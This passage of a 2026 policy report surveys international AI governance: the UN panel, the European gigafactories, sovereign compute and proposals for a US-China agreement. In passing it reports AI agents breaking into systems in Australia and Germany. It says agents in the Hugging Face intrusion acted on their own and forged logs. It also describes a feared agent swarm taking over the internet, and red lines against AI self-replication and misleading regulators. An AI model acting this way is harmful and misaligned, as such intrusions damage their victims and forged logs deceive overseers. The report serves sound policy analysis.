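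Burnham has since named his G20 plan the "Manchester Compact". According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he wants agreement that people can step in when AI goes wrong, that developers report incidents quickly, that independent experts can check them, and that AI serves the public and stays out of the wrong hands. Three of these four points resemble the statement he did not sign. The main difference is the venue, since Britain will chair the G20, which includes the United States and China.

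### The UN panel and what it may recommend

In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting of governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The 40 panel members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and serve in a personal capacity, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

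The General Assembly's resolution requires the panel's reports to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and to deal only with non-military AI. The panel may find that a safeguard fails in most tests, or compare how different rules have worked, but it may not tell governments which rule to adopt. The UN's climate scientists work under a similar restriction. The limit to non-military AI excludes the understanding on military decisions that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen.

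The panel can still give strong warnings. It published its first thematic brief, on AI safety and the loss of human control, on the day of the Finnish and Norwegian launch (WAM, 2026). Aguirre writes that the panel described current safeguards as "unravelling" after the Hugging Face intrusion. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed both documents and encouraged experts from frontier laboratories and safety institutes to work with the panel. The panel needs their help because companies hold much of the evidence on the strongest models. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the panel had warned in its July report that policymakers might get the evidence they need too late to act.

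The United States opposed the panel before it had written anything. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The panel nevertheless includes two Americans.

### The first Global Dialogue

Governments, companies and researchers met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, computing and access to AI) first. Most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). The submissions were voluntary, so they are not a survey of world opinion, but they suggest why a UN agreement on frontier models would be difficult. A government whose citizens have little access to AI has less reason to use its influence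 to restrain models built elsewhere.

China's message suited these governments. Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026) reports that Jia Guide, China's representative in Geneva, spoke about closing the gap in access to AI. He defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose its AI products without having to take sides. Fu made the same point more sharply in September, criticising the "exclusive small circles" that powerful countries form around technology. The Irish Times took this as an attack on Pax Silica.

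Capacity-building and safety partly overlap. Song Haitao, a panel member who directs an AI research institute in Shanghai, told the meeting that developing countries lack the ability to assess models, audit their security and help set standards, according to Xinhua's Chinese service. A country that learns to audit a model can use it with more confidence and contribute to international testing. The signatories of the Finnish and Norwegian statement tried to use this overlap when they asked for every region to have access to trusted evaluation. Without funding, the request is unlikely to win over many of the governments that ranked capacity-building first.

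The Geneva meeting ended with a general appeal for inclusive and beneficial AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said that week that agreement among the UN's 193 members was "almost impossible". The second Dialogue, to be held in New York in May 2027, would be a natural place to begin studying an international institution, but the Dialogue is a forum for discussion and cannot create one.

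Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, has suggested another route, a UN framework convention like the one on climate change. Under such a convention, states first agree on general aims and a procedure, then negotiate detailed limits. This makes it easier to join but slow to take effect. Governments adopted the climate convention in 1992 and its first binding emission targets in 1997. Frontier models can go out of date within months, so an AI convention would need a way to update its technical rules without a new treaty each time.

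### What can countries without frontier developers do?

Most signatories are middle powers or smaller states. They cannot stop an American or Chinese company from training a model, but they can influence where the company sells it and what the world knows about it.

The EU can already take a general-purpose model off its market. Matthias Spielkamp of the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch thinks governments should use existing laws, because a global agreement would take years and the companies would carry on in the meantime. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce European rules and computer-crime laws against the companies and their executives, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. Aguirre would also bar companies from any market where they fail basic safety requirements.

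This is probably the strongest power these countries have, but many of them also depend on American models. At the G7 summit in June, shortly after Trump had ordered Anthropic to block foreign users, leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to restore access. Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. His argument about American commercial interests was reasonable, but a government that wants Anthropic's Mythos to protect its own networks will find it hard to threaten a ban.

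Customers have alternatives to American models, whose share of use on the developer platform OpenRouter fell from about 70% to about 30% in a year, according to The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026). Chinese models account for much of the rest, and several have weaker safeguards. A safety rule that only drove buyers from Claude to DeepSeek would defeat its purpose, so a condition on market access would have to cover both countries' models. It would work better for paid services than for open-weight models, which users may already have downloaded.

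**Pooled testing.** Few countries can afford an institute like Britain's, but they can divide the work and accept each other's results. Burnham has offered the British institute's expertise to other countries. In November, British and Norwegian ministers agreed to explore sharing knowledge of advanced models' abilities and risks, and best practices in testing, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. Under their October agreement, Britain and Canada will also explore coordinated tests. Britain can therefore help these two signatories with testing without signing their statement.

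A common test would also save companies from repeating the same work in twenty countries, which might persuade some of them to cooperate. To test closed models, the institutes would still need the developer's consent or a law like the EU's. Britain might lose some of its access to American models if it shared more information than the companies had agreed to.

Countries that don't build frontier models can also gather evidence about AI incidents, because some incidents happen there. OpenAI's agents also broke into systems in Australia and Germany, whose leaders both signed the September statement. Investigators in those countries can examine the victims' systems and publish their findings without asking the US government. Twenty governments could agree on a common form for such reports now and let others join later, but the reports would contain little about accidents that stay inside a laboratory.

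On 9 November Macron held a video meeting with about 50 leaders, researchers and company heads. Bessent and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic took part. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the resulting Paris declaration, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Britain and Japan took part without signing. Al Bayan does not mention China among the governments at the meeting.

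Seven companies joined, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that they promised to disclose known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models, and that evaluators' non-sensitive findings would go into a public directory. The French presidency announced no timetable or penalties. Still, within seven weeks of the September statement, some of the companies it addressed had accepted part of what the leaders wanted.

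Bringing the two governments together is harder. The Brussels Times argues that neither Washington nor Beijing intends to slow down and that the rest of the world "is not part of the conversation". The second point was largely true of their September summit, where they agreed on an incident channel between themselves. A third country could still host their experts or propose a definition of an incident. Carney has suggested a "technology stability" body to help set norms. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired and which coordinates financial regulators without a treaty.

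### Two precedents from nuclear diplomacy

Ireland had no nuclear weapons when its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, proposed in 1958 that the UN act to stop their spread. He withdrew his first resolution for lack of support but kept raising the subject, and in 1961 the General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution. It called for an agreement under which nuclear states would not hand over control of their weapons and other states would not acquire any. This became the central bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and Aiken was the first minister to sign it.

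In 2017, a much larger group of states, 122 in all, voted for a treaty that bans nuclear weapons completely. The treaty took effect in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it or given up its weapons because of it. Norway had hosted an early conference in the campaign but did not take part in the negotiations, and neither did most other NATO members.

The number of supporters did not decide either case. Aiken asked the superpowers to keep others from getting nuclear weapons, which suited them both, while supporters of the 2017 treaty asked them to give up their own. Mandatory testing by outsiders is closer to the treaty supporters' request, because it could delay American and Chinese models and expose their secrets. An agreement to keep the most dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists would be closer to Aiken's, and Bessent proposed something similar to China in May. The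 signatories would probably get further with Washington and Beijing by starting with such an agreement and shared incident reports, while using their own markets to press the companies on testing.

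## Europe and other states that try to catch up

Many of the governments that want controls on frontier models depend on American companies for those models, and the US government can cut off the supply quickly. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which did not return until 1 July. Dozens of governments were already paying for sovereign AI, meaning chips, data centres or models that a state can use without another state's permission. The EU has one of the largest plans, but by early December it had not chosen any sites. Governments outside the United States and China have so far found it much easier to gain control of data centres than of chips or first-rate models.

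### What allies lost in June

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence for a particular product, so the department did not have to write a general rule first. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access. Anthropic shut both models down completely the same evening, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026).

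An administration official told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, and that Anthropic had refused a request to pause the release (*Scoop*, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the export controls after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

Allies lost the use of two models for less than three weeks. The letter did not cover older versions of Claude or the models of OpenAI and Google, so most customers had alternatives. Foreign governments cared more about the precedent. They had already faced a similar restriction before June, because Anthropic at first opened its early-access programme for Mythos only to American participants. Foreign diplomats complained about this to Kerry, who describes it in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its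 hopes* (2026).

After the cutoff, even Brussels politicians who like American technology began to warn against depending on it. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament who used to work for Meta, said Europe could not keep building on access that a foreign government can switch off overnight, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. The EU's policy predated the cutoff, as the European Commission had presented a large package on technological sovereignty on 3 June, nine days before Lutnick's letter.

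Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks exposed American surveillance of foreign internet users. He recalls that the Obama administration made real reforms but that foreign distrust lasted. If he is right that distrust will also last after June 2026, restoring access after 18 days undid little of the damage. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, thought the decision had made the administration's programme to export American AI irrelevant, Axios reported in *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026).

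The "trusted partners" scheme that Lutnick offered allies at the G7 summit would leave them just as dependent. CEPA points out that Washington could withdraw this privileged access as easily as it grants it.

### One gigafactory against one American cluster

The EU is trying to catch up by funding up to seven "gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running AI models. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, invited bids on 30 July for four medium-sized sites and three large ones. The EU and the participating states will act as an "anchor customer", promising to buy computing time rather than giving grants for construction, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026).

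The headline figure of €30 billion follows from the subsidy offered for each site. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* puts the EU's share at up to €1 billion for a large project and €500 million for a medium one, or €5 billion for all seven. Member states are to match the EU's share. Public money can cover at most a third of the spending on computing equipment, so the full subsidy implies about €6 billion for each large site and €3 billion for each medium one. Three large sites and four medium ones bring the total to €30 billion.

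Preliminary slides from EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026) give minimum sizes for AI gigafactories in "H100 equivalents", each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. A large site must start with 40,000 and grow to 100,000, and a medium one must grow from 25,000 to 75,000. Meta's data centre in Los Lunas, New Mexico, had exactly 100,000 H100 equivalents until late October, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026). It contained 39,500 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, needed 87 MW for its computers and had cost $3.3 billion. The table scales these figures to the European minimums and compares them with OpenAI's cluster in Abilene, Texas, using an exchange rate of $1.10 to the euro.

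| | Large gigafactory, first phase | Large gigafactory, full size | All seven, full size | Abilene, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 equivalents | 40,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 | 1,019,000 |
| Power for the computers | 35 MW | 87 MW | 520 MW | 824 MW |
| Cost | €1.2 billion | €3 billion | €18 billion | €28 billion |

The minimums would use only €18 billion of the €30 billion. If bidders spent the full €30 billion at Meta's prices, they could buy about a million H100 equivalents. The whole European programme, divided among at least seven countries, would then roughly equal one American cluster of autumn 2026. According to the slides, EuroHPC will adjust its chip count for performance. If it counted actual new chips instead, the comparison would be more favourable to Europe, since a B300 is equivalent to about two and a half H100s.

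Europe is also trying to catch up with data centers that keep growing. EuroHPC expects to choose the gigafactory winners in early 2027, and they will have 18 months to open the first phase and up to another year for the expansion. Epoch AI estimates that the largest single site had 80,000 H100 equivalents in August 2024, so Abilene's current size implies that the largest site's computing capacity has doubled about every seven months. In 2028, when the first gigafactories might open, Microsoft plans to complete a site in Wisconsin with more than 2,200 MW (Epoch AI, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*).

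A large gigafactory running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed could still repeat Grok 4's estimated training run in about five months. Abilene could do the same in two weeks. Five months is tolerable for a company that only wants to train one model, but much worse for a laboratory that has to run hundreds of experiments before it knows what to train.

### Sites, chips and power

By the end of November 2026 the EU had no gigafactory under contract. The Commission had once hoped to select the projects by the end of 2025, and it later set a deadline of 12 November 2026 for bids. In October it had received no bids and extended the deadline, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Having no bids three weeks before the deadline is not very alarming in a tender of this size. It is more worrying that the Commission moved the deadline for large sites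 to 3 December and then to 30 December, as El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports. Bids for medium sites are due on 4 February 2027.

The Commission's Henna Virkkunen called the delay very regrettable. She said member states had asked for time to arrange the financing and contracts, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). Early interest was high, with 77 projects coming forward when the Commission had expected four or five.

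Some of those companies now doubt the business case. In Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, people involved in the bidding say that few European companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. They estimate that 30% of demand is for training and 70% for running models, while the technical requirements call for an even split. Public money covers the chips but not the buildings, staff or electricity. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) notes that only the first-phase money, about €1 billion from the EU, is secure. The rest depends on the EU budget for 2028 onwards, which governments have not yet agreed.

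Serious bidders remain for the AI gigafactories. Telefónica, Banco Santander and the Spanish government are preparing one bid. Telia and Nokia lead another that would connect sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, while Deutsche Telekom is still wary of the economics (TelecomTV, *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*). A Czech company is already building near Prague and will continue even if its bid fails.

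Weak demand for training could lead the gigafactories to serve the companies they are meant to replace. EuroHPC would let a consortium accept "international hyperscalers", the giant cloud companies, as large customers that control their own share of the capacity. American tenants would make the sites easier to finance but would use up European-owned capacity.

The chips will be mostly American. The EU has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, and EuroHPC only encourages bidders to consider European hardware in the second phase. The US government could not switch these chips off the way it switched off Fable 5, but it could refuse to license the next delivery, and the existing chips would be obsolete after four or five years.

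Electricity in the EU costs up to two or three times as much as in the US or China, according to a Commission report cited in KSL's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*. For a gigafactory, this difference is small compared with the cost of equipment. A site that draws 100 MW all year uses 876 GWh, so even a difference of €100 per MWh would add about €88 million a year to the running costs of a site with €3 billion of equipment. Getting a grid connection may be a bigger problem. Companies plan around 800 new data centres in Europe. If they build most of them, the sector's electricity use could rise tenfold, according to a calculation in *EU's AI Data Center Boom Threatens Climate Targets As Energy Demand Soars* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026).

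### €500 billion and 15% of the world's compute

EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told them that technological sovereignty would take at least €500 billion of investment, and promised a financing proposal (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026). The sum covers chip manufacturing, computing capacity and advanced models, according to Report.az's *Costa* (2026). If it overlaps with the Commission's June package, that package accounts for much of it. The National's *'Making our own choices': EU announces blueprint for technology sovereignty* (2026) lists €120 billion for semiconductors, €200 billion for data centres and €100 billion for other cloud and AI projects, €420 billion in all. The Commission expects most of the data-centre money to come from private investors, so the estimate depends heavily on how much companies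 choose to invest.

On 30 November, Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's envoy for industrial AI, proposed raising Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity from under 5% to 15% by 2030, Fakti.bg's *EU Has 18 Months to Catch Up with the US and China* reports. According to his blueprint, as reported in Adevărul's *Europa vrea să recupereze decalajul față de SUA și China*, two American sites with a combined 2.4 GW will have more AI capacity than all of Europe by the end of 2026.

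If Europe has the full 2.4 GW and that is 5% of the world's total, the world has 48 GW. Europe would have to add about 5.6 GW to reach 15%, even if nobody else built anything for four years. Seven gigafactories of the minimum size would supply about a tenth of that. The target is out of reach without very large private investment, probably including some from American cloud companies. Their investment would raise Europe's share of compute without giving Europeans control of it.

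Snabe seems less attached to the target than the headlines suggest. He argues that Europe should build specialised models for factories, hospitals and vehicles, where its companies own data that nobody else has, and should not chase the American and Chinese frontier at any price (Mediafax, *Europa poate învinge SUA și China în cursa inteligenței artificiale industriale*). This is a sensible use of Europe's strengths, but it would leave the continent dependent on others for general-purpose models. Von der Leyen said at the same event that anyone who relies on foreign AI is "at the mercy of others". The blueprint is only advice, and the Commission is consulting on it until 22 January 2027.

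### Where Mistral stands

Europe's best-known developer of general-purpose models is Mistral AI in Paris. The Associated Press reported in July that the company runs one of the EU's largest AI data centres, but that its models have not kept pace with those of OpenAI or of Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. Snabe's blueprint counts 59 notable models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and two from Europe (Britain included).

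Lack of compute is only part of the explanation. Mistral said in December 2025 that it had trained its open-weight model Mistral Large 3 on 3,000 Nvidia H200s. At 40% of peak speed, those chips could have done the estimated computation for training Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in under six weeks, so Mistral had enough hardware for a final training run of that size. Moonshot presumably had more compute for earlier experiments, and it may have had better data and methods. American officials would also point to distillation. A gigafactory would provide more compute for experiments but would not address the other factors.

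### The Emirates, South Korea and Britain

The **United Arab Emirates** has money and energy, and buys American chips on American conditions. In May 2025 it agreed with Trump on a campus in Abu Dhabi of up to 5 GW, with OpenAI as a major user. That November the US Commerce Department granted the Emirati company G42 a licence to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. This is nearly 90,000 H100 equivalents, more than twice the first phase of a large European gigafactory. In exchange G42 accepted security and reporting duties, and it later planned to go further by continuously showing Washington where its chips are. The Emirates have moved much faster than the EU because they accepted dependence on the United States, which the EU wants to escape.

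**South Korea** is building national models. In August 2025 its government chose five teams, gave them chips and data, and set them a target of 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. It planned to drop the weaker teams in rounds. Korea depends on Nvidia for processors, as other countries do, and Nvidia promised it more than 260,000 that October. But the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which Nvidia needs to build its chips, so Korea has more leverage over its supplier than any other country with a national model programme.

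**Britain** spends far less. Its Sovereign AI Unit has up to £500 million to back British AI companies, which would pay for about a fifth of the equipment in a full-sized gigafactory. The Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, which opened in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips and about half a percent of the computing power of the Abilene data centre. Google DeepMind is based in London, but an American company owns its models. Britain's strongest asset is still the testing expertise of its AI Security Institute.

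| | Layers it controls, at least in part | What it still gets from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| EU | chipmaking machines, data centres, Mistral's models, industrial applications | AI chips, most cloud services, the best models |
| United Arab Emirates | data centres and their energy supply, some smaller models | AI chips under licence, the best models |
| South Korea | memory chips, national models, applications | AI processors, the best models |
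| Britain | a small public computing capacity, testing expertise, applications | AI chips, most cloud services, the best models |

### Building on Chinese models

A government that can't train a frontier model can download a Chinese open-weight one, which neither Washington nor Beijing can revoke. These models are also cheap. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost about a sixtieth as much as Anthropic's models, according to Sureka's summary of the Financial Times. Chinese models held four of the top five places on OpenRouter in early June, before Lutnick sent his letter, so price explains their popularity better than fear of American export controls does.

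Governments disagree about whether AI built on Chinese models counts as sovereign. In September 2025, Abu Dhabi's AI university presented K2 Think, a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. In January 2026, South Korea dropped the internet company Naver from its national programme because part of Naver's model used Qwen's weights. Europe has no common position. Siemens, whose supervisory board Snabe chairs, is building Qwen into its design software.

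The Korean rule is strict, but it addresses a real weakness. A downloaded Chinese model stays usable but gradually goes out of date, and its users depend on a Chinese company for the next one. Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship. If other developers did the same, a country that had learned only to adapt Chinese models would be in roughly the position Europe was in on 12 June, but with more time to react.

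Chinese models also pose safety risks. CEPA warned in June that many of them had fewer guardrails than Fable 5 and would probably match its capabilities within months. Kimi K3 soon did so in programming. Anyone who hosts such a model can add filters and train it further, but a small ministry or company may lack the skills to do this.

### A joint frontier model

Several middle powers might share the cost of developing frontier AI if none can afford it alone. In 2025, von der Leyen compared the gigafactories to CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European states have run together since the 1950s. Later that year, researchers including Yoshua Bengio proposed that "bridge powers", countries with real AI abilities that trail the two leaders, pool their computing power, data and staff to develop advanced models. In *The Compute Coalition* (2026), Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy start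 with data centres rather than models. They argue that democracies have only a short time in which to pull ahead.

Ten countries could pay for a cluster like Abilene with €2.8 billion each, so money is not the main obstacle. But if the cluster took 18 months to build and the size of the largest American site kept doubling every seven months, it would open at less than a fifth of that site's size. The countries would have to keep spending at the same rate for years, and any of them could leave after a change of government or a failed budget vote.

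CERN is also an awkward model because it publishes its results, which would be reckless for an AI system that is good at cyberattacks. An alternative is Airbus, which European governments set up to compete with Boeing and which sells a product. The partners in an AI version would have to settle who holds the weights, whether their armed forces may use the model, and who can order a halt if it behaves dangerously. The gigafactories are a discouraging precedent, because the EU was still waiting for bids almost two years after von der Leyen announced them, even though it had a common budget, an existing agency and 18 willing states.

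A coalition that included the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have leverage over the United States that no member has alone. American chip companies cannot operate without these countries' chipmaking equipment and memory, so the US government would be more hesitant to deny the project processors.

### Would more competitors make an agreement easier?

Someone who worries about dangerous AI could reasonably oppose these efforts to catch up. Each additional developer may cut corners on safety, has model weights that could be stolen, and brings in another government that has to agree before anyone slows down. Mistral's last place in the Future of Life Institute's safety comparison suggests that newcomers are not necessarily more careful.

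Nuclear history supports the worry. France built its own bomb in 1960 so that it would not have to rely on Washington, and for three decades it mostly used the standing this gave it to stay out of agreements. It refused to sign the 1963 treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, continued such tests until 1974, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992.

A similar pattern may already exist in AI, because a government with a national champion has something to lose from strict rules. France, Britain, South Korea, Japan and India all have national ambitions in AI, and none of them signed the September call for mandatory testing. But the Emirates and Canada, which have developers of their own, did sign, and Britain had other reasons not to.

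The case for more competitors is that Washington and Beijing have little reason to listen to countries that only buy their products. A state with its own model can refuse an American or Chinese one on safety grounds and still have a model for its hospitals and ministries to use. Having a European model would make the EU's power under the AI Act to take a model off the market a much more credible threat. Engineers who have trained a large model also know where a developer might hide a weak test.

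None of these benefits requires a frontier model, since a substitute that is a year behind can still keep public services running. Existing plans therefore probably do little to speed up the race, because neither OpenAI nor Moonshot has to hurry in response to a European data centre that opens in 2028. A joint project that caught up with the frontier would be more dangerous, because it would add to the pressure to race, but it would also be more useful to its members in negotiations.

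Providing compute for testing would be the cheapest way for Europe to gain standing. One percent of a large gigafactory's compute is 1,000 H100 equivalents, enough for independent evaluators to strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and measure what it can do. The award criteria that EuroHPC presented in June cover the number of chips, the price and the contribution to European autonomy, but do not mention testing models for dangerous abilities.

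## Proposals for a binding agreement and how it could be checked

The detailed plans for a binding US–China agreement on frontier AI have come from outside government, from researchers, campaigners, a think tank and the head of an AI company. They differ mainly in how much China would have to do and what it would get in return. Any limit would need checks, because neither government would trust the other to comply. Inspectors could start counting chips in known data centres soon after a deal, but nobody can yet reliably tell from outside what those chips are being used for.

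### A treaty to stop

The strictest plan comes from the non-profit MIRI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to halt progress towards AI that is substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The halt could last for decades. The United States and China would govern the treaty through a two-member council, which could later admit other states.

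The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2 Thinking took four times the upper limit and training Grok 4 took five hundred times. People could keep using existing models. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 16 H100s would need five years to reach the upper limit, but only 18 days to reach the lower one.

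Members would also have to ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, since better methods would let developers do more with the permitted compute. States that stayed out would face export controls on chips, then sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt their projects.

China would have to let in inspectors, restrict its researchers and give up trying to overtake the United States in frontier AI. In return, it would get an equal say on the council, and the United States would stop advancing its own AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan gives up the American lead, which makes it more attractive to Beijing but very hard to sell in Washington. They also acknowledge that the political will does not exist, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building.

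Scher and colleagues want to stop advancing AI before it can automate much of AI research, because after that governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. By September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought AI's ability to build its successors was already the main reason AI progress was speeding up. If he is right, a treaty signed now would need more intrusive checks than the 2025 draft contains.

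### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a way to restrain rivals without a treaty. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state seemed close to AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin with cyberattacks that spoil a training run and, in an extreme case, bomb the data centre. Each government would expect this and hold back. To keep the threat stable, the three recommend that governments explain the steps of escalation in advance and build data centres away from cities.

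China would not have to sign anything, but it would have to live with American threats while making its own. The weakness is that a government would strike because of an estimate of what a rival's model might soon be able to do, whereas a nuclear power retaliates after an unmistakable attack. If the estimate were wrong, the government could attack a nuclear-armed state over a harmless model. Sabotage would also work badly against progress from better algorithms, because there might be no single building to attack. The threat could discourage one very large, visible project, but it would be dangerous to rely on it instead of knowing what the other side is doing.

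### Amodei's slowdown and the American lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing AI development without halting it. He cites the pace of progress and the Hugging Face intrusion as reasons. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

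He proposes a three-step plan. Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei sets out four levels of possible agreement with China, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article by Aditya Sinha in The New Indian Express. The lowest is a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons. The next is testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, followed by a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement and finally a full pause. Amodei considers a full pause unlikely because it would be so hard to verify, according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*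 in The Indian Express.

Meanwhile Washington would keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and act against smuggling, remote rental and distillation. Amodei argues that a wider American lead over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to negotiate. But he also warns that a swarm could take over the internet within a year, and a deal that becomes possible in three to five years would come too late to prevent that.

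Chinese officials focused on the chip controls. The commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. The foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, was milder, saying that fear-mongering and confrontation would only disrupt global governance of AI (TVN24, *Chiny wbrew trendowi. "Sianie strachu"*). The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX broadly endorsed the essay but did not address its comments on China.

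In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) raises a more serious problem, which is that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it is running out of time to act. He accepts that the United States can't stop while China continues, but cites a warning by FP Analytics that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort if they believed American companies were close to human-level AI. A lead that Amodei wants as a safety margin could therefore provoke the sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe.

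In November Amodei repeated that coordination with China should go together with "holding the line on export controls". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed American legislation that includes a speed limit. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter. The proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic gives something up by delaying, but officials in Beijing cannot verify the delay themselves.

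### Talks before limits

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, wanted the U.S. and Chinese governments to start by discussing the pace of AI development. Its paper *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) called for five results from the September talks: an emergency line for AI, a definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group on pacing, a promise from both sides to publish research on alignment and control, and a joint statement by the two presidents on loss of control.

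The think tank took the phrase "genuine security threat" from a post by China's state broadcaster, which wanted the talks to separate such threats from mere technological competition. The choice was clever because Chinese officials could hardly object to discussing a distinction their own state broadcaster had drawn. The Americans would have opened with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face intrusion and let the Chinese ask questions.

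Washington and Beijing agreed on the incident channel, and their new AI dialogue could cover some of the working group's tasks. They published no definition of a threat and no joint statement on loss of control. On 8 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already dismissed a pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

The Institute for Progress would use the dialogue to prepare ways of verifying a later deal. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether slowing down would do more good than harm, but they want the government to fund verification technology now so that slowing down is an option. Like Amodei, they also want to extend the American lead. Verification research is useful under almost any of these plans and commits neither country to a limit.

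### The scientists' red lines

Chinese and Western scientists have already agreed on some things that no AI system should do. They meet in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in England in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao set out five red lines. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
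- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

These lines apply equally to both countries, so they avoid the main Chinese complaint about Amodei's plan. But they are too vague for a treaty. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so on their own and forged logs, yet Amodei calls the economic damage minimal, so a lawyer could argue that they did not cross the line on cyberattacks. The first line also allows AI to improve AI as long as people approve, which is roughly what the leading companies do now.

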